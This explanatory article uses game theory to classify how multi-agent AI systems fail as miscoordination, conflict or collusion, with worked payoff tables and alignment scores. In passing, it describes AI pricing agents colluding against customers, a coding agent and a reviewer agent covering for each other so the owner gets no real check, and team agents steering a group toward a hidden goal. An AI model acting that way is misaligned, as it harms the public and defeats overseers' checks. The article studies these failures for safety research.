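# How multi-agent AI systems fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion

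## Games, payoffs and what counts as a failure

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents act, and each one's results depend partly on what the others do. An agent here is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a warehouse robot, a program that sets prices, and a language model that negotiates by email. Most research on AI safety has looked at one agent at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that groups of agents bring risks of their own, and that making each agent safe by itself will not necessarily remove them.

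Three invented cases show the range of failures. Two delivery robots meet head-on in a hospital corridor. Both belong to the hospital and share the goal of delivering every parcel. There is room to pass, but both swerve towards the same wall, then both correct towards the other, so they stay stuck and the parcels aren't delivered. In the second case, five firms in a farming valley have each handed their irrigation to an agent, and all five agents pump from one aquifer. Whatever the others take, each agent gets its firm a better harvest by pumping a little more, and after some seasons the aquifer is dry. In the third, two shops on the same street let software set their prices. Neither pricing agent undercuts the other, prices stay well above the competitive level, and the shops prosper at their customers' expense.

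An engineer who inspected any of these agents alone might find nothing wrong with it, because the failure comes from how the agents' goals relate to each other. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on others' decisions, has precise terms for these relationships.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is by that player's own standard. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, write a game as a pair *G* = (*S*, *u*), where *S* contains every combination of strategies and *u* gives each player a function from those combinations to the real numbers. A strategy can be a single move or a complete plan for a long interaction. It can also be mixed, meaning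 that the player picks among its moves with fixed probabilities.

A player's payoff can include the welfare of others. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) gives the example of a sister who cares about her brother but may still come into conflict with him.

The same moves can make very different games, depending on the payoffs. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) gives the example of Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, who are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, their interests are directly opposed. If both win whenever they get off at the same station, their interests coincide and their only problem is to make matching choices. If both gain from meeting, but Holmes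 gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another, their interests partly align and partly conflict. In all three versions, each man's best choice depends on what he expects the other to do.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known game of the mixed kind takes its name from a story about two prisoners. A prosecutor offers each of them freedom in return for testimony against the other. If both stay silent they get token sentences, and if both confess they both go to prison, though with early parole. More generally, two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate (stay silent) or to defect (confess). Axelrod uses these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

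| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If row and column are two of the pumping agents, cooperating means drawing modestly on the aquifer and defecting means drawing heavily. A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest payoff, given the others' strategies. If column cooperates, row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If column defects, row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is row's best response either way, and by the same reasoning it is column's too. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

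That outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) notes that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for the argument for defecting to apply. Better information about the other side would therefore not help.

One argument against defecting matters more for AI agents than for people, because two agents that run on the same underlying model may expect to choose alike. They would then see only two possible outcomes, 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so cooperating looks better. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Standard game theory excludes this reasoning because a best response takes the other player's choice as given, but Hammond and colleagues list it among the lines of research that might reduce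 conflict between similar AI agents.

Mutual defection is a bad outcome by two measures. The first is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no player can be made better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is off the frontier because both players prefer mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes are on it, including the two in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 0, so an outcome on the frontier can still be unfair. The second measure, total payoff, is cruder and just adds the two players' payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives 6, the lopsided outcomes 5 and mutual defection 2. Part of this ranking is in Axelrod's definition of the game, which requires mutual cooperation to give each player more than taking turns at exploiting each other would. Here it does, since 3 exceeds the average of 5 and 0.

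An outcome can be a failure by one measure and not by another. In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6 to a car, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each, a total of 6. If they split up, the total would be 8, but on a single trip the car on the beachfront would get 2 instead of 3. Both cars do better only if they can take turns on the autobahn or toss a coin for it, which gives each an average of 4.

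Adding up agents' payoffs also assumes that they are measured on a common scale. Multiplying all of one agent's payoffs by ten doesn't change its preferences, but it can change which outcome has the highest total. The Pareto frontier avoids this problem because finding it doesn't require comparing one agent's gains with another's.

### When the game is played again

In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times. The players did not settle into constant defection. Flood and Dresher suspected that the Nash equilibrium was a poor guide to what sensible people do. John Nash, who had defined it, commented on their draft that the result was weak evidence about a game played once.

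In a repeated game, the same players meet again and can remember what happened. If both know that there will be exactly a hundred rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last, because there is no future left to influence. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument depends on the players knowing which round is the last. Axelrod shows that cooperation can emerge even between egoists if they don't know when their dealings will end, as in most real cases, because each can make its next move depend on the other's last one.

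Nash pointed out that such an open-ended game amounts to one with a fixed chance of ending after each round, or one in which players discount later payoffs at a fixed rate. Many AI agents learn with this kind of discount.

### What an AI agent's objective is

For people, payoffs summarise preferences. For an AI agent, it is less obvious where the numbers come from.

The clearest case is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides the field by how designers assign rewards. Teammates share one reward function, competitors have rewards that sum to zero, and agents in the mixed setting have individual rewards that sometimes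 conflict. A designer can thus give two agents exactly the same objective, which two people rarely have.

But the reward is only the designer's attempt to write down a purpose. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) note in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that learning algorithms have a well-documented tendency to find solutions that nobody expected or wanted. If the firms in the valley care about the harvest but reward their agents for litres pumped, the agents may score well until the aquifer fails.

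An agent that runs on a large language model has no such running score once deployed. Its objective comes from the dispositions it acquired in training, the developer's standing instructions (the prompt), and the user's current request. These can conflict, as when a traveller asks for the cheapest flight but the booking company has instructed the agent to favour its partner airlines. An experimenter can write a payoff table into the prompt, but the table only describes the task, and the experimenter still has to find out whether the model's choices follow it.

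### Agents and their principals

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Because an agent's objective may differ from its principal's, one set of payoffs is often not enough to describe a game. Sourbut and colleagues therefore define a delegation game, which has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals. Only the agents choose strategies, and their combined choices determine the payoffs in both sets.

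A problem of control arises between an agent and its principal. A self-driving car may take the autobahn when its passenger would rather see the sea, or it may have the right aim but miscalculate the route. A problem of cooperation arises between agents. Two cars may both obey their passengers perfectly and still end up in the same traffic jam. Dafoe and colleagues call the first kind of relationship vertical and the second horizontal. Work on AI alignment, which tries to make an agent's preferences match what its principal intends, deals mainly with the vertical kind.

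Good control does not guarantee cooperation. Sourbut and colleagues prove that there are two-player, two-action games in which every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and responds optimally, yet the only equilibrium leaves the principals arbitrarily far below their best attainable welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, if each agent's payoffs are identical to its principal's, the principals end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Both principals might have been better off if both agents had served them a little less faithfully.

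### Who judges

So far we have measured outcomes by the payoffs of the players in the table. The two shops show the limits of this measure. If cooperating means setting a high price and defecting means setting a low one, the shops' game can have the same payoffs as the pumping agents' game. The shops' agents both cooperate and get 3 each, so by their own standard and their principals', they have succeeded where the pumping agents failed. One of Axelrod's early examples of cooperation is two firms that keep prices high "to their mutual advantage and at the expense of the consumer".

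Suppose the customers together lose 8 when both prices are high and 2 when both are low. The total for everyone is then 3 + 3 − 8 = −2 with high prices and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 with low prices, so low prices give the higher total, whereas high prices did when only the shops were counted. The Pareto frontier still doesn't rule out high prices, because moving to low ones makes the shops worse off. Calling the high prices a failure requires either a judgment that the customers' loss outweighs the shops' gain or an existing rule, such as competition law, that reflects that judgment.

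Whether an outcome counts as a failure therefore depends on who is judging it, which could be the agents (by their own objectives), their principals, or outsiders whom the game leaves out. The choice of judge hardly matters for the two robots, because the hospital and both robots rank the outcomes the same way. It matters a good deal in the original story of the prisoners, because mutual silence is the best joint result for the prisoners but a bad one for the prosecutor, who designed the offer to prevent it.

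### Where the idea comes from

The idea that the mix of shared and opposed interests shapes what can go wrong goes back to Schelling. When he wrote, Nash had proved that every game with finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium, but game theorists still understood zero-sum games such as chess far better than any others. Schelling placed zero-sum games at one extreme and coordination games, whose players rank all outcomes identically, at the other. He called the wide range of games in between "mixed-motive". The background paper for the 2005 economics Nobel Prize, which he shared with Robert Aumann, credits him with stressing that almost all decisions involving several people are of this kind. AI research was slow to adopt this scheme. Dafoe and colleagues brought it into the field in 2020. In a rough citation count, they found that machine-learning papers directed around 10 to 15 per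 cent of their multi-agent citations to work on purely opposed interests, against 2 per cent for economics papers. Yet the great majority of the 144 distinct games with two players and two strategies contain some common interest. Hammond and colleagues later classified risks on the same scale, and also by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

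## Sorting failures by what agents want and whether they should cooperate

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly shared or completely opposed, and by whether we want the agents to cooperate, as in a team task, or compete, as in a market. Together, these distinctions make a grid of six cells.

| | Identical objectives (common-interest game) | Partly shared objectives (mixed-motive game) | Opposed objectives (constant-sum game) |
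|---|---|---|---|
| **We want cooperation** | Miscoordination | Conflict | (empty) |
| **We don't want cooperation** | Collusion | Collusion | Collusion |

The two delivery robots stuck in the corridor go in the top left cell, because they share a goal and the hospital wants them to get past each other. The pumping agents go in the top middle cell, because all five firms want the aquifer to last but each also wants a bigger share of the water. The two shops' pricing agents also have mixed interests, since both profit from high prices but each would profit more by undercutting the other. They go in the bottom row because the public wants shops to compete.

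### Why one cell is empty

The top right cell is empty because cooperation can't fail in a constant-sum game. The payoffs in such a game add up to the same total in every outcome, say 100. If an outcome were off the Pareto frontier, another outcome would give at least one agent more and no agent less, so its total would exceed 100, which contradicts the definition. Every outcome is therefore on the frontier, and the agents have no joint gain to miss.

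Fewer situations meet this condition than one might think. Suppose two firms' agents litigate over a patent worth 100, and each firm spends 15 on the case. Whatever one firm wins of the patent's value, the other loses, but each would have kept its 15 if they had agreed on the court's result without a trial. The game is therefore mixed-motive rather than constant-sum, and the wasted 30 counts as conflict.

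Dafoe and colleagues point out that purely opposed interests occur almost only in two-player games, because a third player usually gives some pair a reason to join forces. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied such pairs in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. In their game Matching, three players each pick one of two actions. If all three pick the same action, each gets 1/3. If one player picks differently, it gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each.

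If one player's choice is fixed, the other two do best when both pick the opposite action, but a player that switches alone gets nothing. Unless the learning agents started at this best solution, they gradually moved towards the fixed player's action and got 1/3 each. The total for all three players is 1 either way, but each of the two learning agents gets 1/6 less than it could have.

Hughes and colleagues also generated 1,000 random symmetric games with three players and two actions. In 54 per cent of them, one player could behave in a fixed way that left the other two better off cooperating but tempted not to. Random payoff tables are a poor guide to how often real agents face this problem, but the result shows that the cell is empty only when we count every player. Cooperation can fail between two of the three if those are the only players we care about, though we may call the same alliance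 collusion if we care about the third.

### What the labels cover

Agents have identical objectives if they rank all outcomes the same way, as teammates do if they care only about whether the team wins. These are easy to confuse with symmetric objectives, where swapping the agents' names leaves the game unchanged. Two agents competing for a prize that only one can win have symmetric objectives, but each prefers the outcome in which it wins. The distinction matters for AI agents because they are easy to copy. Two copies of one model, each instructed to get its client the best deal, have conflicting interests if one client is buying from the other.

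Few people share an objective in this strict sense. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two teammates who both want to win the match but also care who scores the deciding point. In practice, they relax the requirement and treat two self-driving cars on the same road as having a common interest, because a crash would harm both far more than risky overtaking could benefit either. The border between miscoordination and conflict is therefore a matter of degree.

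"Conflict" here means any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier, which is much broader than the word's ordinary meaning. It includes wars and lawsuits, but also a race between countries to weaken their laws, or AI assistants reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can decide later. The agents need not threaten each other or even know of each other. Hammond and colleagues chose the word to distinguish these cases from failures among agents with the same goal.

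Other researchers draw the lines elsewhere:

- *MECoBench* (2026), a test of agents that work together in embodied environments, uses "conflicts" for duplicated work on a shared task. With one model, the rate at which agents grabbed the same object rose to 57.4 per cent in teams of five. In the grid this is miscoordination.
- Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, at one point use "miscoordination" for locally rational policies that do global harm, a description that fits the dry aquifer.
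- Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, apply "miscoordination" to failures among cooperating agents, such as misread messages and botched handoffs of work.

Anyone who compares failure rates across such papers has to check what each one counted.

Collusion fills the whole bottom row because it is defined by the effects of cooperation, whatever the agents' objectives. The standard example is a market, where agents' objectives are partly shared. Agents with identical objectives can also collude. If one agent writes code, another reviews it, and both want only to see the code approved, they will cooperate smoothly and the owner won't get the real check they wanted. *Colosseum* (2026) studies collusion inside teams, where some members coordinate to steer the group from its official objective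 towards a hidden one of their own.

Collusion is hardest to find examples of when agents have opposed objectives. If the objectives are truly opposed and no one else is involved, two agents have nothing to gain by colluding. Two poker players can share information to cheat a third, but with no third player they have no reason to. If a designer gives a worker and its checker opposed scores and they still cover for each other, the scores didn't match what the agents were actually pursuing.

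### One game, two verdicts

The verdict on the two shops depended on whether we counted their customers' interests. An example with prices shows why. Suppose both shops sell the same kettle, which costs them 20, and each can charge 30 or 26. A hundred people would pay up to 40 for a kettle, and another twenty would pay up to 28. Buyers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the two if the prices match.

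If both shops charge 30, each sells 50 kettles at a profit of 10 per kettle and earns 500. If one drops to 26, it sells to all 120 buyers at a profit of 6 per kettle and earns 720, while the other earns nothing. If both charge 26, each earns 360.

| | Shop B charges 30 | Shop B charges 26 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A charges 30** | 500, 500 | 0, 720 |
| **Shop A charges 26** | 720, 0 | 360, 360 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma where charging 26 means defecting. If the shops are the only players, mutual undercutting is off the Pareto frontier, so it belongs in the same cell as the dry aquifer.

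We can also count the buyers, measuring their gain as the difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay. At a price of 30, the hundred keen buyers gain 10 each, or 1,000 together. At 26, they gain 14 each and the other twenty gain 2 each, which makes 1,440. Mutual undercutting is now on the frontier, since any move away from it makes either a shop or the buyers worse off. It also gives the highest total for shops and buyers combined, 2,160 against 2,000 when both shops charge 30. The extra 160 comes from the twenty people who buy a kettle only at the lower price. The shops' agents have the same objectives and moves as before, but mutual undercutting counts as a success once the buyers are included, rather than a failure.

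Game theory can count as cooperation what competition law forbids. *Games With Tolerant Players* (2017) lists price competition between firms among its social dilemmas, situations in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. It says that a player cooperates when he plays his part in the combination of strategies that maximises social welfare. The firms are the only players, so only their welfare counts, and a firm cooperates by keeping its price up. *Reciprocal Altruism as a Felony*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, says that firms do this "strictly for the money" and examines it under competition law, which forbids it as price fixing.

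In the grid, whether "we" want cooperation therefore depends on who "we" are. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the perspective of an individual pursuing its own goals from that of a planner seeking the welfare of a population, but the planner must still choose which population. The shops' trade association and the city's competition authority could both claim to plan for the common good, yet they would want opposite things from the same two agents.

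### The case for sorting by objectives

Agents' objectives alone don't determine whether an outcome counts as a failure. The case for still sorting failures by objectives rests on three claims: objectives predict how agents behave; miscoordination, conflict and collusion have different causes; and different causes call for different remedies.

Dafoe and colleagues write that the alignment of agents' payoffs fundamentally shapes how they interact, and that decades of social science support this. Payoffs have this effect because they determine what an agent can gain by lying, threatening or helping. If the two robots can talk, one can say that it will pass on the left, and the other can believe it, because neither gains from deceiving the other. But a shop that promises to keep its price at 30 would earn 220 more by breaking that promise.

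But agents with the same payoffs can behave very differently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports, mostly from experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate, even though the signals don't change the payoffs. How a designer connects the agents can also matter. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that estimated probabilities. When the agents criticised each other's answers, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. When they worked in sequence, later agents committed to a confident estimate without checking that earlier ones had found real evidence. The paper suggests that one could predict such failures from the configuration alone. It draws on only a few cases, but all the groups had the same kind of task, so differences in objectives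 can hardly explain why they failed differently.

A weaker version of the claim is consistent with these findings. Agents' objectives limit what they have reason to do, but which of those things they do depends on other facts. This is still useful to an investigator because, when agents with the same goal fail, a misunderstanding is a more likely cause than a lie.

If each agent knew exactly what the others were about to do, the robots would pass each other at once, but the pumping agents would keep pumping because they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This suggests that the two failures have different causes. Pierucci and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call miscoordination a "proper failure", in which agents don't reach their objectives, whereas conflict and collusion follow from agents' pursuit of high utility, even when training was meant to discourage the behaviour.

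This division does not hold in the middle of the scale. In the Stag Hunt game, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If both hunt the stag, neither gains by switching to a hare, so selfishness does not stop them from cooperating. But hunting the stag is the better choice on average only if the other hunter is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same, so two cautious hunters may both settle for hares.

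That outcome is off the Pareto frontier, and the hunters' preferences are not identical, since if one hunter is to be left with nothing, each would rather it were the other. Strictly by the definition, then, both hunting hare is a case of conflict. But as in the corridor, the cause is that neither hunter can be sure what the other will do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* includes the game in its tests and calls it "coordination-flavored".

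Bargaining can fail in a similar way. Two agents may each be willing to accept several divisions of a contract, but lose it because they insist on different ones. Hammond and colleagues say that having several possible solutions can cause conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary published alongside their work, describes conflict as a failure to cooperate "due to differing goals". That wording includes a cause, whereas the full definition requires only a mixed-motive game and an outcome off the frontier. Some causes, such as private information, can also produce both miscoordination and conflict. The claim about causes therefore holds for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for games of pure common interest, but in the games between them the label alone doesn't identify the cause.

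Better communication often fixes miscoordination. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's assistant for a flight to Sydney. The assistant passes on the request in a sentence that omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the assistant has to fill in a form instead, the booking agent sees that the departure airport is blank and asks for it before buying a ticket.

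The remedy for the aquifer is to change the payoffs, because no form would save it. An agent that breaks a rule would receive *u* − *S*, where *u* is its original payoff and *S* is the penalty. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the penalty works if it exceeds the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation the best response in both cases. The same fine would not help the robots, which already lose by blocking each other.

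Preventing collusion means making cooperation harder. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which restricting sellers to a coarser grid of prices obstructed collusion. They also expect agents to miscoordinate less as AI improves and agents communicate and reason better. But they think conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' own objectives work against the outcome we want.

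The choice of remedy depends on who can apply it as well as on the cause of the failure. If one company owned all five farms in the valley, it could give the agents a single goal, the total harvest over many years, and the conflict would disappear without any fine. Five separate firms would need an agreement or a regulator. Reid and colleagues therefore sort multi-agent systems by who governs them (one organisation, several under shared rules, or nobody in particular) and identify who can act on each risk. A fine requires someone who can detect violations, judge them and collect the money, and an open network may have nobody who can do this.

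MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, is better suited to an engineer who wants to know where a faulty system broke. It draws on more than 1,600 annotated records from seven multi-agent frameworks, according to the companion paper on collusion in markets, also called *Institutional AI* (2026). MAST's fourteen failure modes fall under faulty specification and design, misalignment between agents, and problems in checking or ending a task. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) criticizes both MAST and the classification by Hammond and colleagues for naming failures without offering ways to measure, for example, how fast a false belief spreads through a group. Without such measurements, it is hard to tell whether a remedy has worked.

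These alternatives address other questions, so they can be used alongside a classification by objectives. The grid itself has a more awkward problem. It divides the top row by objectives but puts everything in the bottom row under one name, even though objectives also affect which remedies work against collusion. Each of the two colluding shops would gain by cheating, so an authority can exploit that by offering leniency to the first one that confesses, much as the prosecutor did with the prisoners. The same offer wouldn't work on a coder and a reviewer that both want only to see the code approved, because neither has a reason to betray the other.

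## Measuring how far agents' interests agree

The two colluding shops differ from the coder and the reviewer in how far each pair's interests agree. The grid has only three columns for the level of agreement, and most real cases fall in the middle one. Game theorists can measure agreement more exactly by breaking payoffs into parts or by computing a score.

### A shared part and an opposed part

Any two-player game can be split into two games, one in which both players receive the same payoff and one in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If an outcome gives the players *u*₁ and *u*₂, each receives (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 in the first game. In the second, player 1 gains (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/2 and player 2 loses the same amount. Adding the two amounts gives *u*₁, and subtracting the second from the first gives *u*₂. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) credits Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai with observing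 that every two-player game has exactly one such split.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the split looks like this:

| Row's move, column's move | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part (for row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the players pooled their payoffs and divided them equally, each would receive exactly the shared part. Row would then do better by cooperating, getting 3 rather than 2.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 rather than 1 against a defector. The temptation to defect therefore comes entirely from the opposed part, where defecting gains row 2.5 whatever column does. In the shared part, defecting loses row 0.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 against a defector. That leaves net gains of 2 and 1, which lead both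 players to defect.

In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, removing the rivalry between the players isn't enough to ensure cooperation. If mutual cooperation pays each player 4 and mutual defection 3, while a lone defector still gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0, the shared part is 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 2.5 when only one player defects. Even with pooled payoffs, a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, so each has a reason to cooperate only if they expect the other to do so.

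Kalai and Kalai use the split to propose a settlement for players who can make agreements and pay each other. They call it the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. Each player starts with the highest payoff in the shared part. Player 1 then adds the amount they can secure in the opposed part, and player 2 subtracts the same amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the highest shared payoff is 3 and neither player has an advantage in the opposed part, so each gets 3.

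However, the split depends on the units of the payoffs. If we double all of row's payoffs, row's preferences stay the same and both players still defect. But the shared part is now 4.5 for mutual cooperation and 5 when row defects against a cooperator, so some of row's temptation to defect has moved into the shared part. If the payoffs are euros, this reflects a real change, because the pair now earns the most, 10 in total, when row defects and column cooperates. The coco value would give row 5.5 and column 4.5, so row has to hand over 4.5 of its 10. But if the payoffs are rewards that two designers chose independently, on their own scales, the factor of two is arbitrary, which makes the split arbitrary too.

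### Incentives and side effects

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) divides a game into three components instead of two. The first, the nonstrategic component, is the part of a player's payoffs that the player's own choice cannot affect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, row's two possible payoffs average 4 if column cooperates and 0.5 if column defects, and only column's choice determines which average applies. Subtracting these averages leaves row's incentive to choose one move over the other: 1 for defecting and −1 for cooperating against a cooperator, and 0.5 and −0.5 against a defector.

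They then divide the incentives into a potential and a harmonic component. The potential component contains incentives that fit a single function of the outcome, called the potential, which rises by the same amount as a player gains by switching moves. The harmonic component contains incentives that lead players through a cycle of moves. Matching pennies is purely harmonic. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The loser always wants to switch, and after four switches the players are back where they began.

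Games without a harmonic component always have an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, and several simple learning rules are known to reach one. Purely harmonic games almost never have such an equilibrium, but they always have one in which every agent chooses each of its moves with equal probability.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 has no harmonic component. Its potential is 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do, so the players have the same incentives as a team whose goal is mutual defection. The harm is in the nonstrategic component, because a player who defects lowers the other's average payoff from 4 to 0.5 and has no incentive to avoid this. Without that component, the players would make the same choices, but mutual defection would pay each of them 0.5, mutual cooperation would pay each −1, and mutual defection would be on the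 Pareto frontier.

Candogan and colleagues prove that, in general, the nonstrategic component never affects which outcomes are equilibria, but that one can make a game's pure equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes by changing only this component. An engineer who wants to know whether learning agents will settle on an outcome should therefore look at the potential and harmonic components, but whether that outcome is good also depends on the nonstrategic component.

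Someone who sees what players choose, and even knows how much each choice gains them, may be unable to tell whether their interests agree or clash. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) studies games whose incentives match those of both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes such a game if we raise the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2, because defecting then gains a player exactly 2 whatever the other does. The incentives would be the same in a common-interest game where both players receive 2 for every defector, and in a zero-sum game where every defector takes 2 from the other player.

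The three-part decomposition also depends on how we write the game down. *Decomposition of Games* (Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues, 2020) doubles one player's payoffs in matching pennies. The only equilibrium is still for both players to choose at random with equal odds, but the game is no longer purely harmonic. Listing one of a player's moves twice also changes the decomposition. This matters for agents that act by writing text, because they can word the same offer in many ways and the analyst must decide which wordings count as separate moves. According to Abdou and colleagues, duplicated moves do not affect Kalai and Kalai's split.

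### A score for collective alignment

Sourbut and colleagues reduce the comparison to one number, collective alignment, which works for any number of agents. They measure how far each agent is from an imaginary agent that cares only about the welfare of the whole group. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract each agent's average payoff *c*ᵢ from its payoffs *u*ᵢ, so that only the differences between outcomes count.
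2. Measure the strength *m*ᵢ of the agent's preferences by squaring these centred payoffs, adding them up and taking the square root (the Euclidean norm). Divide the centred payoffs by *m*ᵢ to get *v*ᵢ.
3. Add up all the agents' centred payoffs and divide by the sum of their strengths. The result, *μ*, stands for the group's welfare.
4. Find the distance between *μ* and each *v*ᵢ, average these distances with more weight for agents with stronger preferences, and subtract the average from 1.

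In symbols:

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (*m*ᵢ / Σⱼ *m*ⱼ) · ‖*μ* − *v*ᵢ‖, where *μ* = Σᵢ (*u*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ) / Σᵢ *m*ᵢ

The definition allows other ways of centring and measuring payoffs, but Sourbut and colleagues use the mean and the Euclidean norm in their experiments.

For two agents with the same average payoff and equally strong preferences, the formula reduces to 1 minus the size of the opposed part divided by the size of either agent's centred payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, row's average payoff is 2.25 and its centred payoffs are 0.75, −2.25, 2.75 and −1.25, with a norm of √14.75, or about 3.84. The opposed part is 0, −2.5, 2.5 and 0, with a norm of √12.5, or about 3.54. The score is 1 − 3.54/3.84, or about 0.08. The same calculation gives these scores for five games:

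| Game | Payoffs | Collective alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | The winner gets 1 and the loser −1 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.08 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 each for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, 0 for hunting the stag alone | 0.29 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2 for meeting at one's favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other's, 0 for not meeting | 0.57 |
| Pure coordination | 1 each for matching choices, 0 otherwise | 1 |

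Schelling's three versions of the story about Holmes and Moriarty are matching pennies, pure coordination and the Battle of the Sexes.

A score of 1 means that all the agents have identical preferences. Lower scores are harder to interpret because they depend on the scale of the payoffs. If we multiply the row player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by ten, the score rises from 0.08 to 0.70, although both players still defect. It rises because the group's welfare now consists mostly of the row player's payoffs, so the row player's preferences closely match the group's. Sourbut and colleagues designed the score to ignore changes that preserve the group's ranking of outcomes, but this change alters the ranking, because the total payoff is now highest when the row player defects and the column player cooperates. An analyst with no common scale for the payoffs could first rescale them so that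 all the agents' preferences have equal strength, but that is also a decision about how much each agent's interests count.

The score also depends on the choice of norm. In a worked example, Sourbut and colleagues measure size by the largest single centred payoff because it gives cleaner numbers, though they note that this norm doesn't meet all their requirements. With this norm, and with payoffs centred on the midpoint of their range, the Prisoner's Dilemma scores 0, the same as matching pennies. The scores are therefore useful for comparing games measured in the same way, but there is no threshold above which a group is safe.

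Agents with a low score can still have something to gain from each other. The two kettle shops score only 0.03, yet each earns 140 more when both charge 30 than when both charge 26. If we count the buyers as a third player, the score falls below 0.01.

### Two games on the border

Failures in the Battle of the Sexes and the Stag Hunt are conflict by definition but look like miscoordination. Splitting a game into shared and opposed parts shows how much of the problem would remain if the players' interests were identical.

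If two stag hunters pooled their catch, they would get 4 each from the stag or 3 each from two hares. If only one hunted the stag, they would share the other's hare and get 1.5 each. Each hunter would then do best to hunt the stag if he thought the other was more than 37.5 per cent likely to join him, half the 75 per cent he needs without pooling. But if each expected the other to hunt hare, both would still hunt hare, which would be miscoordination in the strict sense.

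In one example of the Battle of the Sexes, two firms' agents must each choose a file format for exchanging orders. If both choose the first firm's format, that firm gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second firm's format, the payoffs are reversed, and if the formats differ, neither firm gets anything. Matching on either format is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses its own firm's format with probability 2/3. The formats then differ five times in nine, and each firm gets 2/3 on average, less than the 1 it would get if both agents chose the other firm's format.

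If the firms pooled their payoffs, either match would be worth 1.5 to each of them. Agents that couldn't predict each other's choice might then pick a format at random with equal odds, and they would fail to match half the time. The rivalry raises the failure rate only from 1/2 to 5/9, so most of the failures come from difficulty coordinating.

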